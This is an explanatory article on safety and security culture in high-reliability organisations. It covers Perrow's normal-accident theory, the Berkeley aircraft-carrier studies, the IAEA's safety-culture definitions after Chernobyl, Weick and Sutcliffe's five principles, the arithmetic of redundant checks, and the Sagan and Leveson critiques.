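# Safety and security culture in high-reliability research organisations

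## What are high-reliability organisations, safety culture and security culture?

A high-reliability organisation (HRO) runs hazardous, complex operations for long periods with far fewer serious failures than its hazards would suggest. The standard examples are aircraft carriers, air traffic control and some nuclear power plants. Safety culture is the set of shared assumptions, priorities and habits that determine how an organisation treats the risk of accidents. Security culture is the equivalent for the risk of theft, sabotage, leaks and misuse. These ideas developed around nuclear power and the armed forces from the 1980s onward, and people now apply them to universities, biological and weapons laboratories, and companies that develop artificial intelligence.

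### Three Mile Island and the "normal" accident

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania overheated, and more than half of its core melted. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied the accident and built a general theory on it in *Normal Accidents* (1984). *Accidents, Normal*, his later encyclopedia entry on the theory, traces the meltdown to four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have dealt with any one of them. Together they produced correct but misleading instrument readings, and the operators, following their training, made matters worse by cutting back the high-pressure injection of water. About two hours in, a new arrival saw what was wrong. Perrow thinks the whole core could otherwise have melted and broken through the containment.

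He did not think the company had tried very hard to prevent accidents, but it alarmed him more that trying hard might not have been enough, because the problem was how the plant's parts fitted together. He used two properties to describe how they did.

Interactive complexity is the potential for parts of a system to affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or cannot understand in time. Its opposite is found in a linear system, such as an assembly line, where a fault in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end. A chemical plant is less linear because it may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one, so a problem in the later stage can affect the earlier one. A tightly coupled system has little slack. A change in one part quickly changes the others, the steps must follow in a fixed order without delay, there is only one way to do the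 job, and spare people or supplies help only if the designers provided for them.

The two properties vary independently, which is why Perrow drew them as the axes of a chart:

| System | Interactions | Coupling | What a failure does |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | Complex | Loose | Surprises are common, but people can find a substitute, wait or reverse a decision |
| Dam | Linear | Tight | Engineers can understand the failure, but cannot isolate it from the rest of the structure |
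| Nuclear plant | Complex | Tight | Small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw and spread before anyone understands them |

Perrow put research and development firms in the same corner of his chart as universities. His reasons for placing universities there concern teaching and administration. A stand-in can cover for an absent teacher, and students can take courses in a different order. A campus laboratory that grows a dangerous virus might belong elsewhere on the chart. Perrow himself suggested genetic engineering and software failures as newer examples of risky systems.

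In this theory, an accident is "normal" if the possibility of it is built into the system, even if it is very rare. Most accidents, even in dangerous industries, come from component failure or mismanagement and could have been prevented. Perrow counts the Challenger space shuttle, the Bhopal gas leak and Chernobyl among the preventable ones. For systems that are complex, tightly coupled and able to kill hundreds of people at once, he advised abandoning them, shrinking them, or redesigning them to be simpler and more loosely coupled.

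### The Berkeley group and its puzzle

In the mid-1980s, three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that had avoided failure. Todd La Porte was a political scientist and former Marine pilot, Karlene Roberts a psychologist and Gene Rochlin a physicist, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*. Karl Weick, an organisational theorist then at the University of Texas, soon joined them. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts recalls that a run of catastrophes with organisational causes had interested them, but that they chose to study organisations that were highly prone to failure but had not failed.

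Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, granted that the idea of normal accidents seemed "as well grounded in experience as in theory". On that view, most organisations doing hazardous work under time pressure should fail spectacularly sooner or later. Yet a few seemed to do such work every day, at close to full capacity, with almost no serious errors. To understand how, the researchers chose to study the US Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system, and Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility that ran both a power grid and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant.

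The aircraft carriers' reliability was the hardest to explain. One senior officer asked the researchers to imagine San Francisco airport shrunk to one short runway that rocks from side to side, with aircraft landing and taking off at the same time, crews refuelling them with the engines running, live bombs lying about, and a workforce of 20-year-olds, half of whom had never seen an aeroplane close up. Utilities and air traffic control could explain their records by long training, careful selection and stable teams, but a carrier replaced half its officers every year and nearly its whole crew about every forty months. No one person knew every task needed to keep the aircraft flying, and the crew learned much of the work from one another because nobody had written it down.

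Rochlin and colleagues came to think that the turnover partly helped. It forced the crew to train people constantly, so all but the most junior were teaching and learning at once, and newcomers kept questioning routines that a settled crew might have stopped noticing. They offered this interpretation, which they drew from observation, as preliminary. The wider project produced a longer account of how such organisations work, which Weick and his colleagues later condensed into five principles. It also started a long dispute with Perrow's side over whether these systems were ever as complex and tightly coupled as a reactor.

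### How reliable is "high"?

There is no agreed limit on how many failures an organisation can have and still count as an HRO. In 1990, Roberts proposed counting the times an organisation could have had a catastrophe but did not, and classing it as an HRO if the count is in the tens of thousands.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, pointed out that this criterion excludes almost no organisation. Most hazardous operations could conceivably fail at any second, so an organisation could avoid failure tens of thousands of times and still have an accident every day. They wanted organisations judged by accident rates for a given activity over a common period of operation. By that standard, they wrote, aircraft carrier landings compare rather poorly with many other high-risk activities.

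The Navy's own figures, reported by Flight Safety Australia, show that it lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. These totals are not adjusted for how many aircraft the Navy had or how often they flew, and even a steep fall does not establish what level of reliability counts as "high". Johnston remarks drily in *What do we really know about HROs* that the original organisations had run nearly free of error "in the researchers' view in any case".

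Another drawback of counting catastrophes is that the count reflects luck as well as management, as Perrow's discussion of Bhopal shows. The 1984 leak at Union Carbide's Indian plant killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. The US government afterwards counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential. None became another Bhopal, because other conditions were missing, such as the right wind or a crowded neighbourhood with no warning.

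Rochlin tried a different approach in 1993, with six criteria that Roberts still regards as drawing fairly clear boundaries. In outline:

- The organisation must stay highly reliable or lose permission to operate.
- It must also deliver a high level of service.
- It cannot easily trade a little safety for a little more capacity.
- It avoids learning its main task by trial and error, for fear that the first error will be the last trial.
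- It has to manage a complex technology in real time, in conditions that it can predict only roughly.
- Outsiders notice and criticise any decline almost at once.

These six are mostly demands on an organisation, which could face all of them and still have a terrible accident. They help identify where high reliability matters, but they leave the threshold as vague as before. Roberts concedes that researchers still mostly choose their cases by first deciding which organisations are, or ought to be, highly reliable. She also finds it disconcerting that "HRO" has become a marketing label. It is safest to use the term to describe what an organisation must do and how it does it, and to treat the accident record as separate evidence.

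### Chernobyl and safety culture

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine and spread radioactive material across much of Europe. The term "safety culture" first appeared that year, in a summary of the accident by the nuclear safety advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations-affiliated body. The group first put most of the blame on the operators. In a revised account that drew on new information, *The Chernobyl Accident* (1993), it gave much more weight to the reactor's design. It also widened its criticism of safety culture, concluding that the accident "flowed from deficient safety culture" at Chernobyl and throughout the Soviet bodies that designed, operated and regulated nuclear plants (quoted in *Much ado about safety culture*, 2006).

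The term became common before anyone had settled its meaning. The advisory group defined safety culture in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the combination of traits and attitudes, in an organisation and its people, that ensures "as an overriding priority" that safety issues at a nuclear plant get "the attention warranted by their significance". The current wording, on the IAEA's *Safety Culture* web page, replaces "nuclear plant safety" with "protection and safety", so it also covers other work with radiation.

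The definition covers both the framework that managers provide (clear responsibilities, enough staff, training and audits) and how people at every level respond to it. The group insisted on both because staff can follow a good procedure mechanically and fail to notice when it no longer fits. It also expected any organisation reading the definition to reply, "But this is what we do already", so it added questions for self-examination, including a set for research organisations.

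The definition has a weakness of its own. It describes a good safety culture, so strictly an organisation with bad habits would have no safety culture at all. Most later writers use the term neutrally, for whatever shared habits an organisation has, good or bad. The National Research Council's *Safe Science* (2014), an American study of academic chemistry laboratories, takes this line: safety culture is an organisation's shared values, assumptions and beliefs about safety at work, or more simply the relative importance of safety there. The committee behind it found no uniform definition in the literature and leaned on Edgar Schein, a psychologist who pioneered the study of organisational culture. Schein distinguished three levels:

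- **Behaviour and artefacts**, which any visitor can see: goggles by the door, or people wearing them.
- **Beliefs and values**, which members will state if someone asks.
- **Underlying assumptions**, which members take so much for granted that they rarely state them.

A chemistry group might keep goggles by the door and sincerely believe in safety, but still assume that capable students don't delay an experiment to ask for help. On a busy night, its members are likely to act on that assumption rather than on their belief in safety.

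This is the reason for separating culture from safety climate, which is what staff say, when surveyed, about how much safety matters where they work. A questionnaire records opinions and stated values at one moment, and it is cheap enough to repeat every year. It captures assumptions only indirectly, because people cannot easily report what they have never noticed. Everyone in the chemistry group just described might truthfully agree that "safety comes first here", and the climate score would be excellent. Researchers and managers often use the two words interchangeably, and a figure for "safety culture" usually comes from a climate survey.

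### Security culture

Nuclear agencies defined security culture on the same pattern. The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Culture* describes it as an assembly of characteristics, attitudes and behaviour in individuals, organisations and institutions. In the current version, from the IAEA's *Self-assessment of Nuclear Security Culture in Facilities and Activities*, its purpose is to "support, enhance and sustain nuclear security". Without the word "nuclear", the definition also applies to a virus collection or a computer network.

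Security culture is defined in much the same words as safety culture, but it deals with deliberate acts rather than accidents. The adversary may be a thief, a saboteur, a spy, or someone who wants to turn research into a weapon. Adversaries look for weaknesses, such as a door that staff leave unlocked, and change their plans when staff start locking it. Some are insiders, and the insider threat is the risk that someone with legitimate access steals, sabotages or leaks. A year without known incidents is also weaker evidence of good security than of good safety, because an explosion is obvious but a copied file may leave no trace.

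Biologists distinguish biosafety from biosecurity. Biosafety is protection against accidental exposure to biological agents or their accidental release, and biosecurity is protection against their theft or deliberate misuse. A locked freezer can serve both purposes, but the two sometimes conflict.

### Research organisations and the research cycle

The classic HROs provide services such as landing aircraft or supplying electricity, whereas research organisations produce knowledge and new technology. Research organisations that handle serious hazards also differ considerably from one another.

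In a university group, a principal investigator, the senior scientist who leads it, controls the money and the work. The university sets rules, but much of daily practice depends on the principal investigator. The National Research Council's committee warned that agreement about safety breaks down more easily in loosely structured organisations and where groups have wide discretion over how they work. Most universities fit this description. A national laboratory is larger and more hierarchical, and works mainly for a government. Some national laboratories design nuclear weapons. A high-containment facility handles dangerous pathogens in sealed rooms with filtered air, and may belong to a university or a government. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains and releases the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its hazards include harmful behaviour by a model, misuse by customers,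 and theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone with enough computing power could use to run a copy.

Work in all of these places passes through roughly the same stages, known together as the research cycle:

1. **Idea and design.** Researchers choose a question and a method, and with them many of the hazards.
2. **Funding.** A funder, or a company's management, decides whether to pay for the work.
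3. **Approval.** A committee, regulator or manager decides whether it may go ahead, and on what conditions.
4. **Conduct.** Researchers run the experiments or train the model.
5. **Publication or release.** The results, materials or product leave the hands of the people who made them.
6. **Follow-up.** Somebody watches what happens next, deals with leftover materials and passes on the lessons.

Projects rarely move through these stages in order. A surprising result in the fourth stage can send a team back to the first with a more dangerous project than the one the committee approved. Unlike a bad landing on a flight deck, which the crew can wave off, publication cannot be undone once other people have read the method.

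## How do high-reliability organisations find and handle risk?

The Berkeley researchers studied this question by watching people work. Roberts recalls that formal interviews and questionnaires were of little value, because researchers need to know roughly what goes on before they can use either. The project began with a one-day workshop aboard the aircraft carrier USS Carl Vinson, where managers from the Navy, air traffic control and the power utility concluded that they faced much the same challenges. Rochlin and colleagues then followed the Carl Vinson and the USS Enterprise under four captains, from training off California to the South China Sea.

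Watching people shows what they do but is a poor way to find out which of their habits keep them safe. Roberts tells a story, probably untrue, about an army gun drill in which one man always stood to the side with his arm out and his fist clenched. Nobody could explain this until a veteran of the First World War said that the man's job had been to hold the horses. She thinks HROs probably keep some obsolete routines too, and the researchers knew too little of the organisations' histories to spot them. Critics have also objected to the researchers' choice of organisations with good records.

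### From fieldwork to five principles

In *Some Characteristics of One Type of High Reliability Organization*, Roberts (1990) argued that existing research did little to explain organisations that could do great physical harm, and studied nuclear-powered aircraft carriers to identify the processes needed to run them safely. In 1991 Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini described how authority shifts as work speeds up. Two years later Karl Weick and Roberts explained flight-deck coordination as a "collective mind".

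Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld combined these findings in 1999. According to Psych Safety's *Organizing for High Reliability*, a summary of their paper, they shifted the explanation of reliability from an organisation's structure to what its members notice and do from moment to moment. They named five processes that together produce "mindfulness", a detailed awareness of what is happening and the capacity to act on it.

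*Managing the Unexpected* (2007), Weick and Sutcliffe's book for managers, brought those processes, now usually called principles, to a wide audience. Preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify and sensitivity to operations mainly help people identify a risk early. Commitment to resilience and deference to expertise help them respond once something has gone wrong.

Weick and Sutcliffe explain the principles through the Cerro Grande fire, in which people mostly failed to follow them. On 4 May 2000 a crew lit a planned fire at Bandelier National Monument in New Mexico to burn off 300 acres of fuel that could feed a larger fire. The fire escaped and burned 48,000 acres, 235 homes and 39 buildings at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the United States designs nuclear weapons. It caused about $1 billion in damage. Weick and Sutcliffe already had their principles when they analysed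 the fire, so the case does not test them.

### Identifying risk

Preoccupation with failure means treating any lapse, however small, as a possible symptom of a fault in the wider system. This depends on people reporting their own mistakes and near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld give the example of a sailor who reported that he had lost a tool. A loose tool can wreck a jet engine if it is sucked in, so his report grounded all the aircraft, and his superiors commended him for making it. Psych Safety also retells their story of an engineer who received champagne for admitting a costly error. Civil aviation runs national reporting systems based on the same idea.

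A large number of reported errors can therefore be a good sign. The 1999 paper drew on Amy Edmondson's 1996 finding that better-led hospital nursing units reported more errors than others. Nurses in those units were more open about mistakes, so a manager who judged units by their error reports would have penalised the better-led ones.

This principle addresses the danger that small faults will slowly accumulate and eventually combine. Before the Bhopal leak, gauges and alarms were out of order, and workers had failed to reinsert a plate that isolated water from the system. The manuals were in English, which plant staff could not read, and high turnover had left the plant short of experienced workers. In the two weeks before the Cerro Grande burn, four planned fires nearby had escaped. Once the burning began, the crew could not put out the inner edge of the strip they had burned as a barrier.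 Around midnight the "burn boss", who directs the operation, sent exhausted firefighters down the mountain, leaving six people to hold a surprisingly active fire.

Each of these was a weak signal, a small anomaly that may be an early sign of a serious failure. Weick and Sutcliffe observe that people normally respond weakly to weak signals, and they recommend responding strongly. Following this advice means many interruptions, mostly for anomalies that lead to nothing. Even the carriers did not follow it consistently. Rochlin and colleagues describe the Navy as a "can-do" organisation, visibly reluctant to admit that it was not ready until the situation was "far into the red zone".

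Reluctance to simplify checks the shortcuts people need in order to act. HROs bring in people with different experience and let them argue before settling on one account of a problem. On the carriers, officers from many units worked out the next day's flight plan through continuous argument, in person and by telephone. They had to reconcile the mission with training, maintenance, weapons and the movement of aircraft around the deck. Each officer pressed his own unit's demands and resisted any that would compromise its safety or future performance. A superior stepped in only when they deadlocked, which was rare. This took far more talk than an order from above, but it made it harder to leave a unit's difficulties out of the plan.

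The characteristic mistake in handling risk is to treat a new situation as a familiar one. In January 2003, debris struck the space shuttle Columbia's left wing 82 seconds after launch. NASA's top managers classed the strike as "almost in-family", meaning that engineers had largely analysed and understood events of this kind. The damage destroyed the shuttle as it returned to Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

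At Cerro Grande, the burn boss reduced the complexity of the fire to a single number by scoring a list of hazards and adding up the scores. He should have used a scale of 1, 3 and 5, but the version on the internet gave 1, 2 and 3, and nobody at the five federal agencies that fight wildfires had noticed. A severe hazard therefore counted as 3 instead of 5, and the total indicated low to moderate complexity. The same judgments on the correct scale would have indicated moderate to high complexity, which would have called for more firefighters on site and on standby. Planners had also finished the ratings weeks earlier, and nobody revised them on the day of the burn. The crew lit a small test fire first, but Weick and Sutcliffe doubt that people easily see reasons to stop when twenty of them are standing there ready to start.

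Sensitivity to operations means keeping an up-to-date picture of what is happening, which may differ from the plan. When an aircraft came in to land on a carrier, almost everyone involved talked and listened on several channels at once. Rochlin and colleagues could at first make little sense of the chatter. They came to see that experienced crew members listened for anything that departed from the expected routine, rather than following every word, and reacted to it almost instantly. Roberts reports that carriers at the time used twenty kinds of communication device, from radios to telephones powered by the speaker's voice, so that urgent information could reach people by more than one route.

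Weick and Roberts described this sort of coordination as a collective mind, which they defined as "a pattern of heedful interrelations of actions in a social system" (quoted in Psych Safety's *Collective Mind in Organizations*). McKinley, Wood and Moon (2011) set out its three parts: people contribute actions to a shared task, mentally represent the whole system, and subordinate their actions to that representation. A sailor preparing the deck for a landing does his own job while keeping in mind the approaching pilot, the officer guiding the aircraft in and the crew still clearing the previous aeroplane, and he adjusts his timing to suit them. Someone who did the same job just as skilfully without attending to the others could endanger the landing. The concept describes good coordination well but gives managers much less guidance on how to produce it.

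When people lack this picture, they can run an operation from a plan or display that barely matches what is happening. Rochlin and colleagues found an example on a new aircraft carrier, where the crew used a scale model of the flight deck to arrange aircraft. The designers had installed the model at right angles to the real deck, where it also blocked the handling officer's view from his only window. The first crew could not position the aircraft effectively.

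### Responding when something goes wrong

Commitment to resilience rests on the assumption that an organisation cannot anticipate every problem. HROs prepare by keeping spare capacity and training people for more than one job. Rochlin and colleagues saw carriers do both. Some units normally worked below capacity so that they could take over from a unit that failed. Carriers had little room for spare crew, however, so the Navy relied more on people who could leave their usual work and form a reserve team. The researchers watched a drill in which people on the bridge played casualties and others had to carry on. Control of fighter aircraft could also pass from the carrier to a radar plane or another ship.

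Resilience also requires people to keep a way out. In a study of the 1949 Mann Gulch fire, which killed thirteen firefighters in Montana, Weick recalled a rule that he and Roberts had heard in their carrier research: never get into anything without making sure you have a way out. The crew at Cerro Grande gave theirs up when they let the inner edge of the barrier strip keep burning, because they could no longer leave the interior unlit. At three in the morning the burn boss asked for twenty fresh firefighters to arrive by seven. Two people he had found himself arrived with a fire engine at six. A larger crew arrived at eleven, two hours later than promised, and a helicopter meant to drop water came without a bucket.

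Deference to expertise means that a decision goes to the person who knows most about the problem, regardless of rank. In the 1999 paper, this principle was called "underspecification of structures". Carrier officers practised it frequently because they changed jobs often. A newly arrived officer outranked his senior enlisted specialists but depended on them to teach him the details of the work, and he had to earn their respect while he learned.

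The corresponding failure is silence in front of a superior. In February 2001 the American submarine USS Greeneville surfaced beneath a Japanese fisheries training ship off Hawaii and sank it, killing nine people. According to an article in the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's newsletter (APSF, 2003), a sonar operator and a control technician did not question their commanding officer's actions, although their job descriptions required them to. The article argues that the submarine went from high to low reliability within hours.

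Organisations can also block expertise when people do speak up. The burn boss at Cerro Grande asked clearly for help, but the dispatcher could not approve the request and had to wait for a supervisor who started work at seven. The case also shows how hard it can be to decide who the expert is. The burn boss knew far more about the fire than the dispatcher, but he was not qualified to direct a high-complexity burn, and the faulty scale had hidden how close this burn was to that level.

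### How authority moves

Deferring to expertise would be chaotic if people renegotiated every decision. HROs avoid this by moving between three ways of working, according to La Porte and Consolini's 1991 account.

In routine periods, a high-reliability organisation runs as a conventional hierarchy in which superiors give orders and staff follow standard procedures. An aircraft carrier, for example, has a steep chain of command and stronger means of enforcing it than any civilian employer.

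As the pace of work rises, decisions move to whoever has the most relevant knowledge, often someone quite junior. When air traffic builds up, colleagues in the control room gather behind the busiest controller to watch for conflicts and offer quiet suggestions. The controller stays in charge, and a supervisor standing nearby may do little more than watch. Managers leave operational decisions to people close to the work, monitor them, and intervene only when they see something about to go wrong, which Roberts calls "management by exception".

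In an emergency such as a fire on a flight deck, there is no time to work out who knows most, so crew members take up roles they have learned and rehearsed. This mode is less flexible than the high-tempo one because it is meant to get many people acting together at once. It also depends on planners having foreseen roughly the right kind of emergency.

Rank remains important throughout. Rochlin and colleagues call it the lubricant that makes the informal arrangements work. Everyone knows who will be in charge when the rush is over, so a senior officer can take advice from a junior one without either losing position.

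The clearest example of authority moving downwards is the rule that lets even the most junior sailor on a flight deck halt flight operations. He has a duty to do so if he sees danger and does not need permission. Superiors may review and even criticise his decision afterwards, but they will not penalise him for being wrong, and they often congratulate him in public if he was right. Industry now calls this kind of right stop-work authority.

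The Navy gives sailors this authority because events on the deck can happen too fast for a warning to travel up the chain of command and an order to travel back. The sailor may also be the only person who can see the problem. A needless halt wastes some time and fuel, but a missed hazard can destroy an aircraft and kill several people.

A rough calculation shows why the protection from punishment is necessary. Suppose that missing a real hazard is a thousand times as bad as stopping for nothing. Stopping is then worthwhile whenever the chance of real danger is greater than one in a thousand. A sailor who follows this rule will raise many false alarms. If his superiors punish him for them, he will learn to wait until he is sure, which may be too late.

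The rule did not cover the whole ship. Roberts thought something similar would help on the navigation bridge, which was more formal and traditional.

### Redundancy and independent checks

HROs have several people check the same critical action rather than relying on one person to stay alert. Setting the gear that stops an aircraft landing on a carrier is a clear example. A hook on the aircraft's tail catches one of four cables stretched across the deck, and a separate engine below controls the resistance of each cable. The crew must set every engine for the weight of the incoming aircraft. If the setting is too heavy, the cable can pull the hook out of the aircraft, and if it is too light, the aircraft can roll off the end of the deck into the sea.

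In April 1987 the Enterprise recorded its 250,000th landing, which represents about a million settings of the arresting gear engines. The ship had no record of losing an aircraft because of a wrong setting. Experienced crew thought that six or seven serious errors had occurred in the whole fleet over twenty years, so Rochlin and colleagues estimated a rate of about one error per million settings. The estimate is based on people's memories, but even a rate several times higher would be impressive for gear that young sailors set by hand up to a thousand times a day.

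Ordinary people can achieve such a rate by having more than one person check the same work. If two checkers each miss 1% of errors, and their misses are independent, the chance that both miss a given error is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. The chance is higher if they tend to miss the same errors.

Now suppose that a tenth of each checker's misses come from a shared cause, such as a wrong figure given to both. Both then miss the same 0.1% of errors, and each misses about another 0.9% independently. The chance that an error gets past both is roughly 0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) = 0.00108, or about 1 in 1,000. This is more than ten times what it would be if all their misses were independent, even though nine-tenths of them still are.

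| Checks, each missing 1% of errors | Independent misses | A tenth of misses from a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Two | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Three | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |

The bottom row matters most for designing a safety system. Adding a third checker makes the system a hundred times better if that checker is independent, but barely improves it if the checker is subject to the same shared cause as the others. Removing the shared cause would help far more than hiring another person.

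The Navy's arrangements fit this reasoning. The four engines were in different compartments, and a separate team set each one by hand, so a confused or careless team could get only its own engine wrong. Only an error from the control tower could affect all four, so the Navy added further cross-checks there. As many as a dozen people around the ship might listen as the tower and the landing signal officer, who stood on the deck, both repeated the settings. People who hear the same wrong weight over the same circuit are not independent checks, so an officer who can see the aircraft is a better safeguard against that mistake.

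The same caution applies to the "buddy system" that Roberts describes, in which one crew member watches another's work. It guards well against a slip of the hand, but less well against a false belief that both people picked up in the same training, or tiredness at the end of a shift they both worked. Critics add that extra checks complicate a system and can lead each checker to rely on the next.

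If carrier crews made 1,000 wrong settings in a million, two independent checks would let through an average of 0.1 errors over the Enterprise's whole history, and two checks with the shared cause would let through about one. Nobody can work out the true figures, because the Navy did not document setting errors that somebody corrected in time. By the standard of preoccupation with failure, this was a serious omission, because those near misses could have shown which checks were working.

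### The conditions for high reliability

These practices are expensive, and the researchers thought organisations kept them up only if leaders put reliability first, even when that was inconvenient. During training, the carriers' officers treated safety as a fixed limit and tried to fly more aircraft, faster, within it. The Navy's promotion system helped. It rated officers of the same rank against one another, but all of them gained if the unit did well and suffered if it did badly. The researchers rarely saw anyone hoard information or undermine a colleague. The submarine service went further, with a safety programme that gives technical authorities the power to refuse certification.

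Ample resources mattered because redundancy looks like waste on an ordinary day. A manager looking for efficiency will notice people who are "just watching" in the ship's combat centre, and will struggle to identify an accident they prevented. Safety margins are another form of spare capacity. Air traffic controllers work to fixed rules that err well on the side of safety, such as keeping aircraft five miles apart. A carrier has much less room for such margins, so its crew has to compensate with skill.

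Skill of this kind takes constant practice. Before each deployment, a carrier's crew spent weeks learning to handle single aircraft, then many more working up to a crowded deck. Rochlin and colleagues followed one ship that lost two weeks of this training to budget cuts and had to finish it during a demanding exercise in mid-ocean. The crew got through, and the referees adjusted their evaluation to compensate, but the researchers judged that the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher. They also suspected that combining two normally separate exercises had contributed to the Enterprise's grounding on Bishop Rock, off San Diego. Each judgment concerns a single ship, but both suggest that compressing training adds risk.

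The remaining condition was outside pressure, which is also one of Rochlin's criteria for an HRO. The Diablo Canyon nuclear plant faced pressure from its parent company, a state regulator and local politics. Outside pressure gives managers a reason to keep paying for precautions during long periods when nothing goes wrong, but only if the outsiders know enough about the work to notice when it gets worse and the organisation cannot ignore them.

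## Is the theory sound, and does it fit research?

The Berkeley researchers built their theory on organisations that appeared to work well. The American armed forces also appeared to handle nuclear weapons well, since no accident with those weapons had caused a nuclear explosion. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan searched the forces' records to find out whether good organisation had prevented one.

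Sagan presented the two theories as rivals, one optimistic and the other, Perrow's, pessimistic. *A Limit to Safety* (2023), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), quotes Sagan's summary of the optimistic view, that with the right design and management "extremely safe operations are possible, even with extremely hazardous technologies".

### Near misses in the nuclear forces

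Sagan used Freedom of Information Act requests to obtain records the government had classified. In *Taming Prometheus*, the sociologist Susan Silbey (2009) describes his findings on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a bomber crash in 1968 and the nuclear alert of October 1973. He found repeated near misses, and in each crisis people broke the rules meant to prevent an accidental detonation. One rule required at least two people to agree before anyone could detonate a weapon, but during the missile crisis aircraft took off with armed nuclear weapons that a lone pilot could have set off.

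Sagan's main evidence about redundancy is the crash of a B-52 carrying four thermonuclear bombs near Thule Air Base in Greenland on 21 January 1968. The plane was one of the nuclear-armed bombers that the United States kept in the air as a backup to its land-based and submarine missiles, so that it could retaliate whatever happened. The conventional explosive in all four bombs went off in the crash and scattered radioactive debris over a wide area. Planners had imagined at least ten ways a single failure might lead to an unintended detonation, but none matched what happened at Thule.

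An independent check can fail to catch an error, as the arithmetic of shared causes showed. Sagan argued that a backup can also cause accidents. Suppose an accident has a one in 1,000 chance of happening in any year, and a backup would prevent nine out of ten such accidents. The backup cuts the yearly risk to one in 10,000. But if it also introduces a new kind of accident with a yearly chance of one in 500, the total risk is about twice what it was without the backup.

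Sagan found little sign of the learning that high-reliability theorists would expect after a near miss. Senior officers and analysts did not apply lessons from one incident to the next. The armed services were rivals, and people feared bad publicity and scrutiny from above, so they kept information to themselves. In *Limits of safety*, a conference summary of his research, Sagan attributed this to the "parochial interests" of an organisation's members. Officers on aircraft carriers, by contrast, reported problems partly because they all gained when their unit did well. Where people expect a report to hurt their unit, secrecy makes it easy for them to suppress it, which is a particular danger in a weapons laboratory.

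Sagan's evidence shows that the nuclear forces did not work as high-reliability theory would require. It is less clear that only luck prevented a disaster. At Thule, designers had built the bombs to withstand the heat and pressure of a crash, and the design worked. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, remark that a reader could take the near misses Sagan describes as proof of good luck or of robust defences.

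The absence of accidental nuclear explosions does not settle the matter either. Even if the chance of one were 1% a year, the chance of going sixty years without one would be about 55% (0.99^60).

### La Porte's reply and Perrow's comment

La Porte answered in 1994 with the article "A Strawman Speaks Up". According to Mathilde Bourrier's *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* (2011), he denied that the two theories competed and said that the Berkeley research could count as a continuation of Perrow's. The Berkeley group had started from Perrow's reasons for expecting failure.

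Commenting in the same journal, Perrow disagreed. He called Sagan's book "extraordinary" and thought it had brought the theory of accidents much closer to maturity. He also suspected the Berkeley researchers of "going native", or growing too close to the crews they studied to judge them objectively. Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia (2009), in *Reconciliation can lead to better application*, reported that he still maintained that normal accidents are inevitable whether or not an organisation follows high-reliability practices.

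The charge of going native is hard to assess because, as Bourrier concedes, the group published little about its methods. Roberts did explain that researchers from different disciplines took different posts around the ship, partly to reduce individual bias. Perrow and Sagan's approach also had a weakness, because they worked largely from documents written after something had gone wrong, and failures are easier to explain in retrospect.

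La Porte had good reason to complain that Sagan made his group sound more confident than it was. Rochlin worried about the label "high-reliability organisation" from the start and would have preferred "reliability-seeking". He also wrote that "making things work better was not the reason for our being there". But a more modest theory is less useful to a manager who wants to prevent accidents, and La Porte's reply, as Bourrier reports it, does not refute Sagan's evidence about secrecy and rivalry.

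The argument continued for years without being settled. One reviewer titled his 2003 essay on it "From Deadlock to Dead End". Another critic, Andrew Hopkins, concluded that even Three Mile Island had not been a normal accident, and doubted that any accident could be one.

### The missing comparison

Bourrier says that the Berkeley group deliberately chose organisations it already thought reliable, and never meant to test a large sample to see which ones qualified. This choice suited a study of how these organisations work, but it cannot show why they are safe.

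Leveson and colleagues object that the researchers who did the HRO studies chose their cases by the outcome they wanted to explain, which social scientists call selecting on the dependent variable. For example, finding that ten airlines with excellent records all hold a safety briefing every morning would not show that the briefings matter, because ten airlines with terrible records might hold them too.

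Silbey adds that many organisations share the features in the theory but are not reliably safe. When one of them fails, she writes, the theory's supporters either blame poor management or change the criteria. Early versions of the theory excluded learning by trial and error and emphasised a single-minded focus on safety, while later versions valued trial and error and allowed for other goals alongside safety. It is legitimate to revise a theory, but if researchers do so after every case that doesn't fit, no accident can count as evidence against it.

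The few existing comparisons give the theory mixed support. Silbey cites a 1995 study by Klein and colleagues, who found that people at different ranks within an HRO held much the same norms, unlike in most organisations, but that norms differed between HROs. Bourrier found in 1996 that two nuclear plants pursued reliability by quite different strategies. Diane Vaughan compared air traffic control with NASA, which had lost two space shuttles, and found that controllers openly discussed even the most minor mishaps while NASA did not. This finding fits the principle of preoccupation with failure, but the two organisations differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the cause.

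This objection succeeds against any claim that the five principles produce safety. It does not discredit the fieldwork as a description.

### Reliability is not safety

Leveson and colleagues, most of them engineers, think both sides confused reliability with safety. Reliability is the probability that a component does what its specification requires, over a given time and in given conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can produce chemicals reliably while poisoning its neighbours, and a plant that never opens is safe but produces nothing.

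An accident can therefore happen when no component has failed. The Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, crashed after its legs unfolded during the descent and produced a brief false signal, as engineers knew such legs would. The software treated the signal as evidence of landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines too early. The legs, software and engines all worked, but the designers had overlooked how they would interact.

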